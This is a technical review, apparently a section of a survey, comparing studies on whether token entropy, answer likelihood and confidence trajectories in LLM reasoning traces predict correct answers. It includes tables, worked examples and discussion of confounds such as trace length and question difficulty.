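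Singal also tested Qwen3-VL on 273 questions from VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, this time measuring how well entropy separated all wrong answers from all right ones. Reasoning entropy had an AUROC of 0.680 and answer entropy 0.595. The gap was largest for free-form answers (0.733 against 0.467) and disappeared when the answer was a number (0.676 against 0.682). This exception may matter for mathematics benchmarks, where most answers are numbers, but it is based on only 77 questions.

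These traces are also very short. Qwen3-VL averaged 60 reasoning tokens for correct "yes" answers on POPE and 74 for false ones. Average entropy over 60 tokens may well reflect the few that determine the answer, but over 20,000 tokens it would mostly reflect routine text.

### Scoring only the most uncertain tokens

Selecting tokens by their entropy instead of their position is another way to deal with routine text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Test-Time Scaling over Perception* for models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. Their measure, critical-token entropy, is the average of a fixed number of the highest token entropies in the response. These high-entropy tokens can be anywhere in the response, including crop coordinates, the reading of a blurred detail or the answer itself.

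The method samples several responses per question, discards the 40% with the highest critical-token entropy in each round and takes a weighted vote among the rest. To test critical-token entropy, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with five other scores in turn and left everything else unchanged. With Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, average accuracy over six sets of image questions was 88.4% for critical-token entropy, 87.5% for answer probability, and 87.7% or 87.8% for the other four.

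This lead is too small to mean much. The same method and model averaged 87.75% on the same six sets in the paper's main results, so two runs of the method differ by about as much as its lead over the best alternative.

Jiang and colleagues argue that using a fixed number of tokens avoids length bias. It does avoid the bias that comes from averaging over all tokens, but it can introduce another. Suppose that 1% of tokens have high entropy and the score uses the ten tokens with the highest entropy. A 2,000-token response has about 20 high-entropy tokens, enough to fill all ten places, while a 500-token response has only about five, so the rest of its top ten will have lower entropy. The longer response would look less certain even if its reasoning were equally good.

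### Why the results differ

Ong and colleagues' main PiCSAR result is for Llama-3.1-8B, a non-reasoning model, on competition mathematics with summed log-probabilities. It fits the pattern Li and colleagues found on MATH, where the whole response is a better predictor than the answer only when token probabilities are multiplied, which is equivalent to summing their logs. Length probably explains much of both results. The PiCSAR result can therefore be correct for that model and score without implying that intermediate tokens are better predictors in general.

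The evidence from reasoning models is fairly consistent that reasoning tokens and answer tokens differ little in how well they help choose among responses to one question. The answer tokens have a small advantage in Zhou and colleagues' data. In Ong and colleagues' selection experiments on MATH500, the two likelihoods gave results within about one percentage point of each other for all three reasoning models. Neither region reliably identifies the right response.

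The results for comparing different questions are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues, like Singal, find that text before the answer works better, while the answer works better in Ong and colleagues' statistics and Li and colleagues' results. Differences between models cannot fully explain this, because the studies disagree even about Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. Its reasoning or summary tokens rank questions better than its answer tokens in Zhou and colleagues' study, but its answer likelihood does much better in Ong and colleagues' statistics.

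The choice of confidence measure is a likely cause of the difference between the two papers' results. For Qwen3-8B, the C-index of the complete response is 0.764 with the logit gap but only 0.647 with negative entropy, which behaves much like an average log-probability. A reasoning score made from log-probabilities is therefore at a disadvantage compared with one made from logit gaps. The C-index also averages hundreds of responses per question, while Ong and colleagues most likely used one. They also forced the answer with a separate prompt, and MATH500 is easier than AIME. Neither paper scores the reasoning and the answer in the same responses with both measures, which would show which of these differences matters.

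## How answer likelihood behaves after a long reasoning trace

Results on answer likelihood may conflict partly because of what the model has written before it answers. A trace that works out an area usually ends by stating it, for example "so the area is 36". The model then gives the answer token "36" a probability close to 1 because it only has to repeat the number. It would be about as certain of a wrong number that followed from an earlier slip, as in the toy example with 2 + 3 × 4, because answer likelihood reflects how well the answer fits the trace.

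An answer likelihood is saturated when nearly every answer gets a probability close to 1. Saturated likelihoods can still rank right answers above wrong ones if the small remaining differences are related to correctness, so the most useful evidence compares the likelihoods of right and wrong answers.

### Hiding the answer in the trace

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this mechanism directly in models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 traces in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had mentioned its eventual answer to a question from OK-VQA, which tests general knowledge about pictures. They masked every mention of the answer and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

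They measured discrimination between questions with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |

Masking the answer in the trace reversed most of the decline in ranking quality. The model then probably has to rely more on the picture and the rest of the trace, so the probability it gives the answer depends on how strongly these support it. Masking the answer also helped on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. But masking random tokens made the ranking much worse there, so removing text from a mathematical trace seems to have other effects too.

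Answer likelihood loses more of its predictive value on some tasks than on others. Welch and colleagues also compared the Instruct model, answering without a trace, with a version trained to reason. On MathVista, the ratio for answer likelihood fell from 0.432 with the Instruct model to 0.011 with the reasoning version, although accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of expert-level questions presented as images, the ratio fell only from 0.450 to 0.357. Agreement among ten samples became a better signal on both benchmarks.

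### How early the answer settles

Saturation only requires the answer to be settled by the end of the trace, but the answer often settles much earlier. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. Across four types of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on an average of only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

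The average combines tasks with very different results. The forced answer stayed the same throughout the trace on 98% of tasks that involved selecting a software tool and 59% of multiple-choice questions, but on only 19% of questions with numeric answers. The trace therefore usually changes the answer in mathematics, but 43% of the reasoning tokens on the numeric questions still came after the last change. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports similar figures for five reasoning models, which wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

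Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* covers two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start of the trace. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes' accuracy started low and rose gradually. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with little or no loss of accuracy.

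Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning may make it appear to settle on an answer later than it did. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) finds that letting the model continue freely often recovers the answer from an earlier point in the trace than forcing does. However, a free continuation can include more reasoning, so the model may not have settled on the answer when the continuation began.

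In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of forced answers typically jumps within a single sentence and then stays high. But they kept only traces that raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, so their results provide little evidence about traces that go wrong. Early commitment by itself therefore doesn't show that wrong answers get high probabilities.

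The text after the trace is also more predictable than the trace itself. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's log-probability with the average for its response, using five models and four mathematics benchmarks. The share of tokens above the average was 3% to 20% higher after the trace than within it. Saturation would produce this difference, but the result is weak evidence for it because the text after the trace includes the summary, which would be easy to predict anyway because it restates the trace. The comparison also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

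### Wrong answers with near-certain tokens

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, using 64 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Qwen2.5-7B is not a reasoning model, but it wrote about 600 tokens per response.

The confidence score is the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the most probable other letter. A score of 10 means the model gave the chosen letter about 22,000 times the probability of that other letter.

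Responses that disagreed with the most common answer to their question had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10. Bahuguna set minimum values of 15 and 60% for these two results in advance and tested them once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

Across all questions, 82.0% of right responses and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10, a difference of 5.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within questions, the average difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to 2.2). The margin was therefore slightly informative about which questions the model would get right, but Bahuguna could not detect any information in it about which responses to the same question were right.

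This test measures only the share of responses above one threshold, so it may have missed a weak signal that would show up in an AUROC. Zhou and colleagues found such a signal in the answer tokens of reasoning models, with a within-question AUROC of 0.633. The benchmark may explain part of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUROC for complete responses was 0.58 on GPQA-Diamond but 0.62 and 0.64 on the two AIME competitions.

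Averaging over the whole response doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is only one of about 600 tokens, so the average almost entirely measures how predictable the other text is. In a subset of Bahuguna's responses, average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, while entropy at the answer token alone was 0.0536.

On these questions, voting among 64 responses raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered it on 56.6% of individual questions. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a large vote will almost never be right. Bahuguna tried using agreement or average entropy in the first few responses to decide when a full vote was worthwhile. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with always voting.

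Bahuguna had a small budget and could not extend the test to reasoning models. Qwen3.5-9B, run on a hosted service, did not reach an answer within 4,096 tokens on any question tried, and longer outputs were too expensive.

### Turning reasoning on and off in the same model

Althoubi used downloadable models instead. Qwen3's thinking mode can be switched on or off, so the study compared the two modes using exactly the same weights, for both the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions. It also included two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family and two non-reasoning Gemma 3 models. This makes eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, for a total of 74,944 responses, half of them from Qwen3.

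With thinking off, Qwen3 still explained its work in about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with 6,300 with thinking on, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong responses to a question give the same answer. If n responses are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

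Suppose three of eight responses are right and five are wrong. If four of the wrong ones give 12 and the other gives 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and 12 wins a majority vote by 4 to 3. If two give 12 and the other three give 15, 18 and 20, the index is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the right answer wins by 3 to 2, although the model is right equally often in both cases.

Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong responses.

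| Benchmark | 8B, thinking on | 8B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The index is higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons. If turning thinking on had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparisons share two sets of weights and the same questions. The 95% interval excludes zero for six of the ten differences.

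The two modes don't make mistakes on the same questions. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong responses to 25 questions with thinking on and 117 with it off. The remaining 25 might be the ones with a tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes had at least two errors. Thinking still raised the index in all nine comparisons with enough questions, and the median difference fell only from 0.133 to 0.124.

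This concentration of errors need not make voting less useful overall, because reasoning also leaves fewer questions for voting to fix. Fewer than half the responses were right on 37% of questions with thinking off and on 14% with it on. On MATH-500, voting over eight responses instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### A coefficient that changes sign

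Althoubi also reports that higher answer likelihood can predict a wrong answer when reasoning is on. The evidence is a model that combines six signals to predict correctness: a probe, answer-token entropy, answer likelihood, trace length, agreement among samples and the number of hedging words. After fitting it on MATH-500, the coefficients for answer likelihood were:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
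|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.176 | +0.129 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.379 | −0.080 |

Turning thinking off changes the sign of the coefficient only at 8B. At 32B the coefficient is negative in both modes, though much closer to zero with thinking off. It is also negative for both Olmo reasoning models and positive for both Gemma models. There are no confidence intervals, so the smaller coefficients could well be noise.

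A negative coefficient here doesn't mean that confident answers are more often wrong. It means that, among responses with the same values for the other five signals, higher answer likelihood goes with a lower predicted chance of being right. Suppose agreement has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness, answer likelihood has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, and the two signals have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. In a linear regression with both signals, in standardised units, the coefficient for answer likelihood is

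(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.7²) = −0.24

Answer likelihood is a useful signal by itself in this example. Its coefficient is negative because its correlation with agreement would predict a stronger correlation with correctness than it has.

Something like this may be happening in Qwen3. Answer-token entropy is closely related to answer likelihood, and Althoubi reports that on MATH-500 it had an AUROC between 0.586 and 0.618 when used alone, for both sizes of Qwen3 in both modes. More certain answers were therefore still more often right. Ong and colleagues' statistics also imply an AUROC of about 0.68 for the forced answer likelihood of Qwen3-8B on this benchmark with thinking on.

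The sign change therefore suggests only that answer likelihood contributes differently alongside the other signals once a model reasons at length. This is compatible with saturation but could have other causes.

### How much confidence weights change a vote

Althoubi tested confidence-weighted voting against plain majority voting in 280 comparisons, weighting votes by one signal from each of the six families or by the fitted combination. None showed a significant improvement after Holm's correction. Even without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about 14.

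The two kinds of vote gave the same result in 98.5% of cases and differed in the other 1,010, an average of 3.6 per comparison. To pass Holm's strictest threshold, a weighting method would need at least 13 differences, all in its favour, so most of the comparisons had almost no chance of reaching significance. One of the weights was agreement, which can't overturn a majority because it gives the most common answer the largest weight.

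When the weighted and unweighted votes differed, the weighted vote had a success rate of 56.3%, which implies an average gain of about 0.2 percentage points over all questions. So confidence weights make very little difference with eight responses, but the test doesn't show that the difference is zero.

Zhou and colleagues gained one point by weighting votes with the confidence of each response's last 500 tokens. They had 256 responses per question, which matters because a weak signal can overturn only a close vote. Each response's weight is its confidence rank, with 1 for the least confident. Suppose a question has only two answers and the score's AUROC within that question is 0.638, their average for this window. The right answer then wins on average even if it trails by 111 votes to 145. With eight responses, the closest losing split is 3 to 5, and the same AUROC gives the right answer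 an average total weight of 15.6 against 20.4, so it wins only if the right responses happen to rank unusually high.

*Deep Think with Confidence* depends on large samples in another way, since it can discard all but the most confident tenth of 512 traces. A tenth of eight responses would be less than one. Althoubi tested only weighting, so those results don't apply directly to methods that discard responses before the vote.

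How well a score works also depends on which part of the response it is computed from. Althoubi's token-probability signals use either the answer tokens, where saturation is most likely, or an average over much more text, so none of them isolates the end of the trace. Part of Zhou and colleagues' gain came from scoring only the end of each response instead of all of it.

The choice of questions probably explains some of the remaining difference. AIME makes up two-thirds of Zhou and colleagues' overall accuracy but only 90 of Althoubi's 1,171 questions. On those 90, confidence weighting gained an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.15 on the 500 MATH-500 questions. Althoubi notes that the apparent gain shrinks as the number of questions grows, as expected from noise. But AIME is much harder than MATH-500, so it may have more close votes for the weights to change.

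## Confidence measured step by step along the trace

A confidence trajectory records how confidence rises and falls along a trace, which is lost when confidence is averaged over the whole trace or its last 500 tokens. For example, confidence may rise steadily in one trace, while another changes course halfway and ends with the same confidence. If traces that change course are more often wrong, the trajectory can help predict correctness where final confidence can't. Several recent studies report that trajectories predict correctness, but few compare them with final confidence alone.

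### Two ways to get a trajectory

Recording token certainty as the model writes takes almost no extra compute. It gives one value per token, such as entropy or self-certainty. The value describes how predictable the next token is, whatever the text is about.

The alternative is to force an answer after each step, as early-exit methods do. For a multiple-choice question, one more run of the network gives the probability of each option. For a numeric answer, sampling several short completions shows how much the answers vary. This variation is usually measured by entropy, computed from each answer's share of the completions instead of from token probabilities. Forcing an answer takes more computation but measures uncertainty about the answer itself.

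The table shows two invented four-step traces, with five completions sampled after each step, for the question "A baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells half of them and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags are there?" The correct answer is 3.

| After step | Trace A: sampled answers | Entropy | Trace B: sampled answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 6, 18, 2 | 1.33 | 3, 3, 6, 18, 2 | 1.33 |
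| 2 | 3, 3, 3, 6, 18 | 0.95 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | 0.50 | 6, 6, 6, 3, 18 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

After step 2 of trace A, for example, one answer has a share of 0.6 and two others have 0.2 each, so the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.95. In trace B, the third step uses all 36 rolls again, even though the baker sold half of them.

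Entropy falls at every step in trace A but not in the other trace. In both, it falls by 1.33 in total and ends at zero, so neither value distinguishes them.

Entropy does not depend on which answer is the most common. If trace B had gone from four 3s and one 6 to four 6s and one 3, its entropy would have stayed at 0.50 and would not have shown the reversal.

### Does entropy fall at every step?

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) applied this method to 300 GSM8K word problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampling five completions per step. A trace counts as monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Of the 221 monotone traces, 152 (68.8%) reached the right answer, compared with 37 (46.8%) of the other 79, an odds ratio of 2.50.

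The size of the total fall did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06, indistinguishable from zero). Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters and its magnitude does not.

The total fall in entropy is small both when the completions disagree throughout the trace and when they agree from the first step, since entropy then starts low. This ambiguity may explain the null result. Agreement from the first step should be common on a benchmark as easy as GSM8K.

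The number of rises also predicted correctness. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, accuracy was 93.2% for traces with no rise, 86.4% with one and 72.3% with two. On MATH-500 the figures were 63.7%, 43.4% and 24.2%.

The 22-point gap in the 300-problem run is probably an overestimate. Three repeats with other random seeds gave gaps between 5.2 and 13.8 points, and the full test set gave 11.5. Overall accuracy was 63% in the first run, compared with about 89% for the same model on the full test set. Random sampling of 300 problems cannot explain a difference that large, so something else about the runs must have differed.

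Five completions also give a very noisy estimate of entropy. Suppose that after each of four steps the model would give one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, so the true entropy never changes. The measured entropy would still rise at least once in about 80% of such traces by chance. If all completions agree at every step, it never rises. The monotone flag therefore partly measures how low the entropy is, not just whether it rises.

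Zhao estimates that the method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, compared with 831 for generating three full responses. When the system answered only the 73.7% of questions on which it was most confident, ranking by agreement among the three responses gave 70.6% accuracy and ranking by monotonicity gave 68.8%.

### A preregistered reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) publicly registered an analysis plan, then repeated the experiment with four models on the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. Cochran departed from the original by generating the traces with more randomness, splitting them into steps at blank lines and allowing at most eight steps.

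The shape effect replicated. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, monotone traces were 9.6 percentage points more accurate on GSM8K and 27.5 points more accurate on MATH-500, fairly close to the original gaps of 11.5 and 33.3. The other two non-reasoning models also had positive gaps on both benchmarks, with 95% intervals that excluded zero.

The result for the total fall held only in part. The fall's rank correlation with correctness for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was −0.018 on GSM8K, which matches the original result, but +0.414 on MATH-500. Zhao had measured the total fall only on the 300 GSM8K problems, so the MATH-500 result contradicts the general claim but not the original measurement.

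Truncation probably does not explain the MATH-500 correlation. The original limit of 600 tokens cut off 36% of the traces, which could have produced the correlation because a trace cut off early is likely to end with high entropy and a wrong answer. But when Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, only 3.2% of traces were left unfinished, and the correlation became somewhat stronger.

A simpler explanation is that the total fall includes the end point. It equals the entropy after the first step minus the entropy after the last, so it will predict correctness wherever the last value does so strongly. The AUROCs fit this explanation:

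| Model and benchmark | Monotone flag | Number of rises | Total fall | Last-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.486 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.738 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.668 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.589 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
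| R1-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.779 | 0.812 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.758 | 0.786 |

Last-step entropy alone beats the monotone flag in all eight rows. That comparison is a little unfair because the flag has only two values and cannot rank traces that share the same one. The number of rises can take more values, and last-step entropy still beats it in every row except Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the row closest to the original experiment.

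Cochran labelled traces in a way that favours last-step entropy. A trace counts as correct if most of its last five completions are right, and last-step entropy is calculated from the same five completions. If they disagree, the entropy is high and the majority answer is also less reliable, even if the trace reached the right answer.

To measure this effect, Cochran relabelled 100 MATH-500 traces using each trace's own answer. The AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.698 for last-step entropy and stayed at 0.660 for the number of rises. With only 100 traces, the remaining difference of 0.04 between the two signals could easily be noise.

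The monotone flag was nearly useless for R1-Qwen-7B, the one reasoning model, because only about 1% of its traces were monotone (17 of 1,319 on GSM8K and 3 of 500 on MATH-500). Longer trajectories have more chances to rise, and the 600-token limit cut off many traces before they reached an answer. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was only 34%, far below what it normally achieves. Last-step entropy may do so well for this model partly because it detects unfinished traces, so the experiment is weak evidence about reasoning models that have enough tokens to finish.

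Cochran could not confirm that the start of a trajectory is enough. In the original 300-problem run, the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap. In the reproduction, they recovered 50% for the same model on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500. The share recovered exceeded 76% only for Mistral on GSM8K, where the typical trajectory had three points, so the first two changes covered all of it.

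### Classifiers trained on trajectories

A researcher can train a classifier on the trajectory instead of choosing a rule such as monotonicity. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) reduces each trajectory to five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits.

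They do this for six trajectories per trace, which makes 30 features. Three concern the next token and three concern the model's eventual answer. In each group, one trajectory is entropy and another is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token or answer. The third measures how sensitive p is to small changes in the model's parameters.

A logistic regression on the 30 features gave these AUROCs in five-fold cross-validation. ProntoQA is a set of short logic problems.

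| Model | GSM8K: profile | GSM8K: self-certainty | ProntoQA: profile | ProntoQA: self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles do well on GSM8K, but the comparison with self-certainty favours them because the regression was trained on labelled answers to the same benchmark, while self-certainty is a single untrained score. Training did not improve the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

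Most of the signal comes from the next-token trajectories. On GSM8K, dropping all 15 answer features, which come from forcing an answer throughout the trace, lowered the AUROC by at most 0.021, and by 0.005 or less for three of the five models.

Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens and suggest that errors can be detected early. But 300 tokens may be most or all of a GSM8K trace. In Zhao's experiment, a larger model from the Qwen2.5 family averaged 235 tokens per trace.

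It is unclear how the shape of the decline in uncertainty relates to correctness. The abstract describes a steeper and less linear fall for correct traces, while the discussion associates a steeper and more linear slope with incorrect ones. In the detailed results, uncertainty usually falls less in incorrect traces, and the difference in linearity between correct and incorrect traces reverses between ordinary and reasoning models. A rule about linearity learned from one kind of model would probably fail on the other.

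Liu and colleagues trained a small network, NeuralConf, to find local patterns in the trajectory itself instead of using summary features. They sampled 128 traces per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,200 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They put all traces for a question in the same split, so the network could not do well just by recognising questions from training.

Liu and colleagues plot the AUROCs but don't give exact values. On all three benchmarks, NeuralConf has a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice test of logical reading, NeuralConf's AUROC is only slightly above chance with the 1.5B model but clearly higher with a 7B model.

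They also trained NeuralConf on 64-token windows from different parts of the trace. Windows near the end generally predicted correctness best, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for late windows. But the AUROCs pool traces from 300 test questions, so it may have learned mainly to recognise hard questions by the confidence of their traces.

### Averaging the answer's probability over the steps

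Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, use forced answers to multiple-choice questions and need no training. After each step they append "Final Answer:" and read off the probability of every option. If qᵢ is the probability after step i of the option that the model eventually chose, and there are T steps, the score is

Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(β·i/T)

A β of zero gives a plain average, and a larger β puts more weight on later steps.

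In the bakery example, sampled shares can stand in for probabilities. The share for the final answer goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 in trace A and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 1 in trace B. The plain averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so trace A, the correct one, scores higher even though both traces end at 1.

On four benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, reading and school science, the weighted score had AUROCs between 0.759 and 0.842 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and between 0.817 and 0.919 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Entropy and token probabilities, averaged over the whole response, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.59. These baselines don't isolate the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement comes from the intermediate steps.

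Weighting the later steps more heavily raised the AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.008 over the plain average. When Yu and colleagues varied β for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC rose until β was about 5 to 10 and then levelled off. With four steps and a β of 10, the last step has 92% of the weight.

Yu and colleagues did not test the last step by itself. The plateau suggests that it might do just as well, but doesn't prove it, because earlier steps with 8% of the weight can still decide the ranking if nearly all the last-step probabilities are close to 1.

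### The likelihood of the correct answer partway through

While Yu and colleagues track the answer the model eventually gave, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) track the benchmark's correct answer in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They cut GSM8K traces at intermediate points, append "The answer is" and compute the likelihood of the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this likelihood only weakly predicted whether the final answer would be correct until late in the trace.

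The same kind of score worked much better with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden positions anywhere in a text instead of always writing the next token. Its score for the correct answer predicted success better than a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge reasoning steps did. The weak result for ordinary models may therefore come from their difficulty answering before they have written out the remaining steps, rather than from a lack of information about the outcome in partial traces.

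A score based on the correct answer is no use in deployment, because anyone who could compute it could check the final answer instead. Horvitz and colleagues propose the score for training, where the answers are known and a model could be rewarded for partial traces that look promising.

Replacing the correct answer with the model's own answer makes the score usable, but the score then measures how settled the answer is rather than whether it is right. In trace B, the share of completions that give the model's final answer, 6, rises from 20% to 100%, while the share that give the correct answer, 3, reaches 80% after step 2 and then drops to zero.

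### Whether the path adds anything to its end point

The closest thing to a direct test is Zhao's regression on the 300 GSM8K problems, which included monotonicity, last-step entropy and trace length as predictors, all on a common scale. The coefficient was 0.36 for monotonicity and −0.07 for last-step entropy, so last-step entropy hardly mattered by comparison.

Cochran fitted the same kind of regression to each model and benchmark and got nearly the opposite result. Last-step entropy had the largest coefficient in every regression, from −0.55 to −1.43, while monotonicity ranged from −0.11 to 0.47. The shared completions probably inflate the coefficients for last-step entropy, but they are unlikely to account for all of the difference.

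The path probably adds information on easy problems, where most traces end with nearly all completions in agreement and the end point therefore can't distinguish between them. On MATH-500, where final agreement varies widely between traces, the end point seems to contain most of the information. A cleaner test would use only traces whose last five completions all agree, and check whether those with an earlier rise in entropy are more often wrong.

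These regressions and the AUROCs from Yu and colleagues and Grünefeld and colleagues all use one trace per question, so they cannot show whether trajectories help pick the best of several attempts.

The best evidence on choosing among attempts comes from Liu and colleagues' voting experiment, which samples 128 traces per question and weights each trace's vote by its NeuralConf score. Replacing majority voting with this weighted vote raised accuracy from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. Each benchmark had 300 test questions, so the gains amount to about two more correct answers on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU.

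## Length and difficulty as explanations of the correlation

A hard question can make the trace long, the model's confidence low and the answer wrong. Across many questions, these three will then be correlated even if none of them affects the others. Difficulty is therefore a confounder that could account for much of the correlation between confidence and correctness. Trace length is another complication, because it predicts correctness on its own and also affects many confidence scores through their formulas.

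### How difficulty can create the correlation

In the simplest causal diagram, difficulty affects trace length, confidence and correctness, and none of those three affects another. The invented numbers below follow this diagram. The model gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, regardless of its confidence, but it is confident more often on the easy ones.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
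|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 42 of 100 right (42%) |

Confident answers are right 36 percentage points more often than less confident ones over all questions, but equally often within each level of difficulty. The same table could illustrate trace length, with short traces in place of confident answers and long traces in place of less confident ones.

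The diagram for real traces is more complicated. Length can change a score directly, as it does with summed log-probabilities. An early slip may also lead to a contradiction, and the model may then write thousands of low-confidence tokens trying to resolve it before giving a wrong answer. The slip is then a common cause of the length, the low confidence and the wrong answer. Comparing responses to the same question does not remove it, because a slip can occur in one attempt and not another. Low confidence and a long trace would then both be real symptoms of an error.

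### How well confidence tracks difficulty

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how several signals correlate with difficulty. They had eight models answer 500 problems from each of two sets of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. The table gives each signal's average rank correlation with difficulty, first for all problems and then for only those the model solved.

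| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, solved | HARP, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes when the question is reworded | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.476 | 0.398 |
| Solution length | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.588 | 0.481 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.150 |

The model writes longer solutions to harder problems even when it solves them, which supports the view that difficulty increases length. In one example, Qwen3-8B solved an equation that 75% of the reference models got wrong, but it answered only two of seven rewordings correctly.

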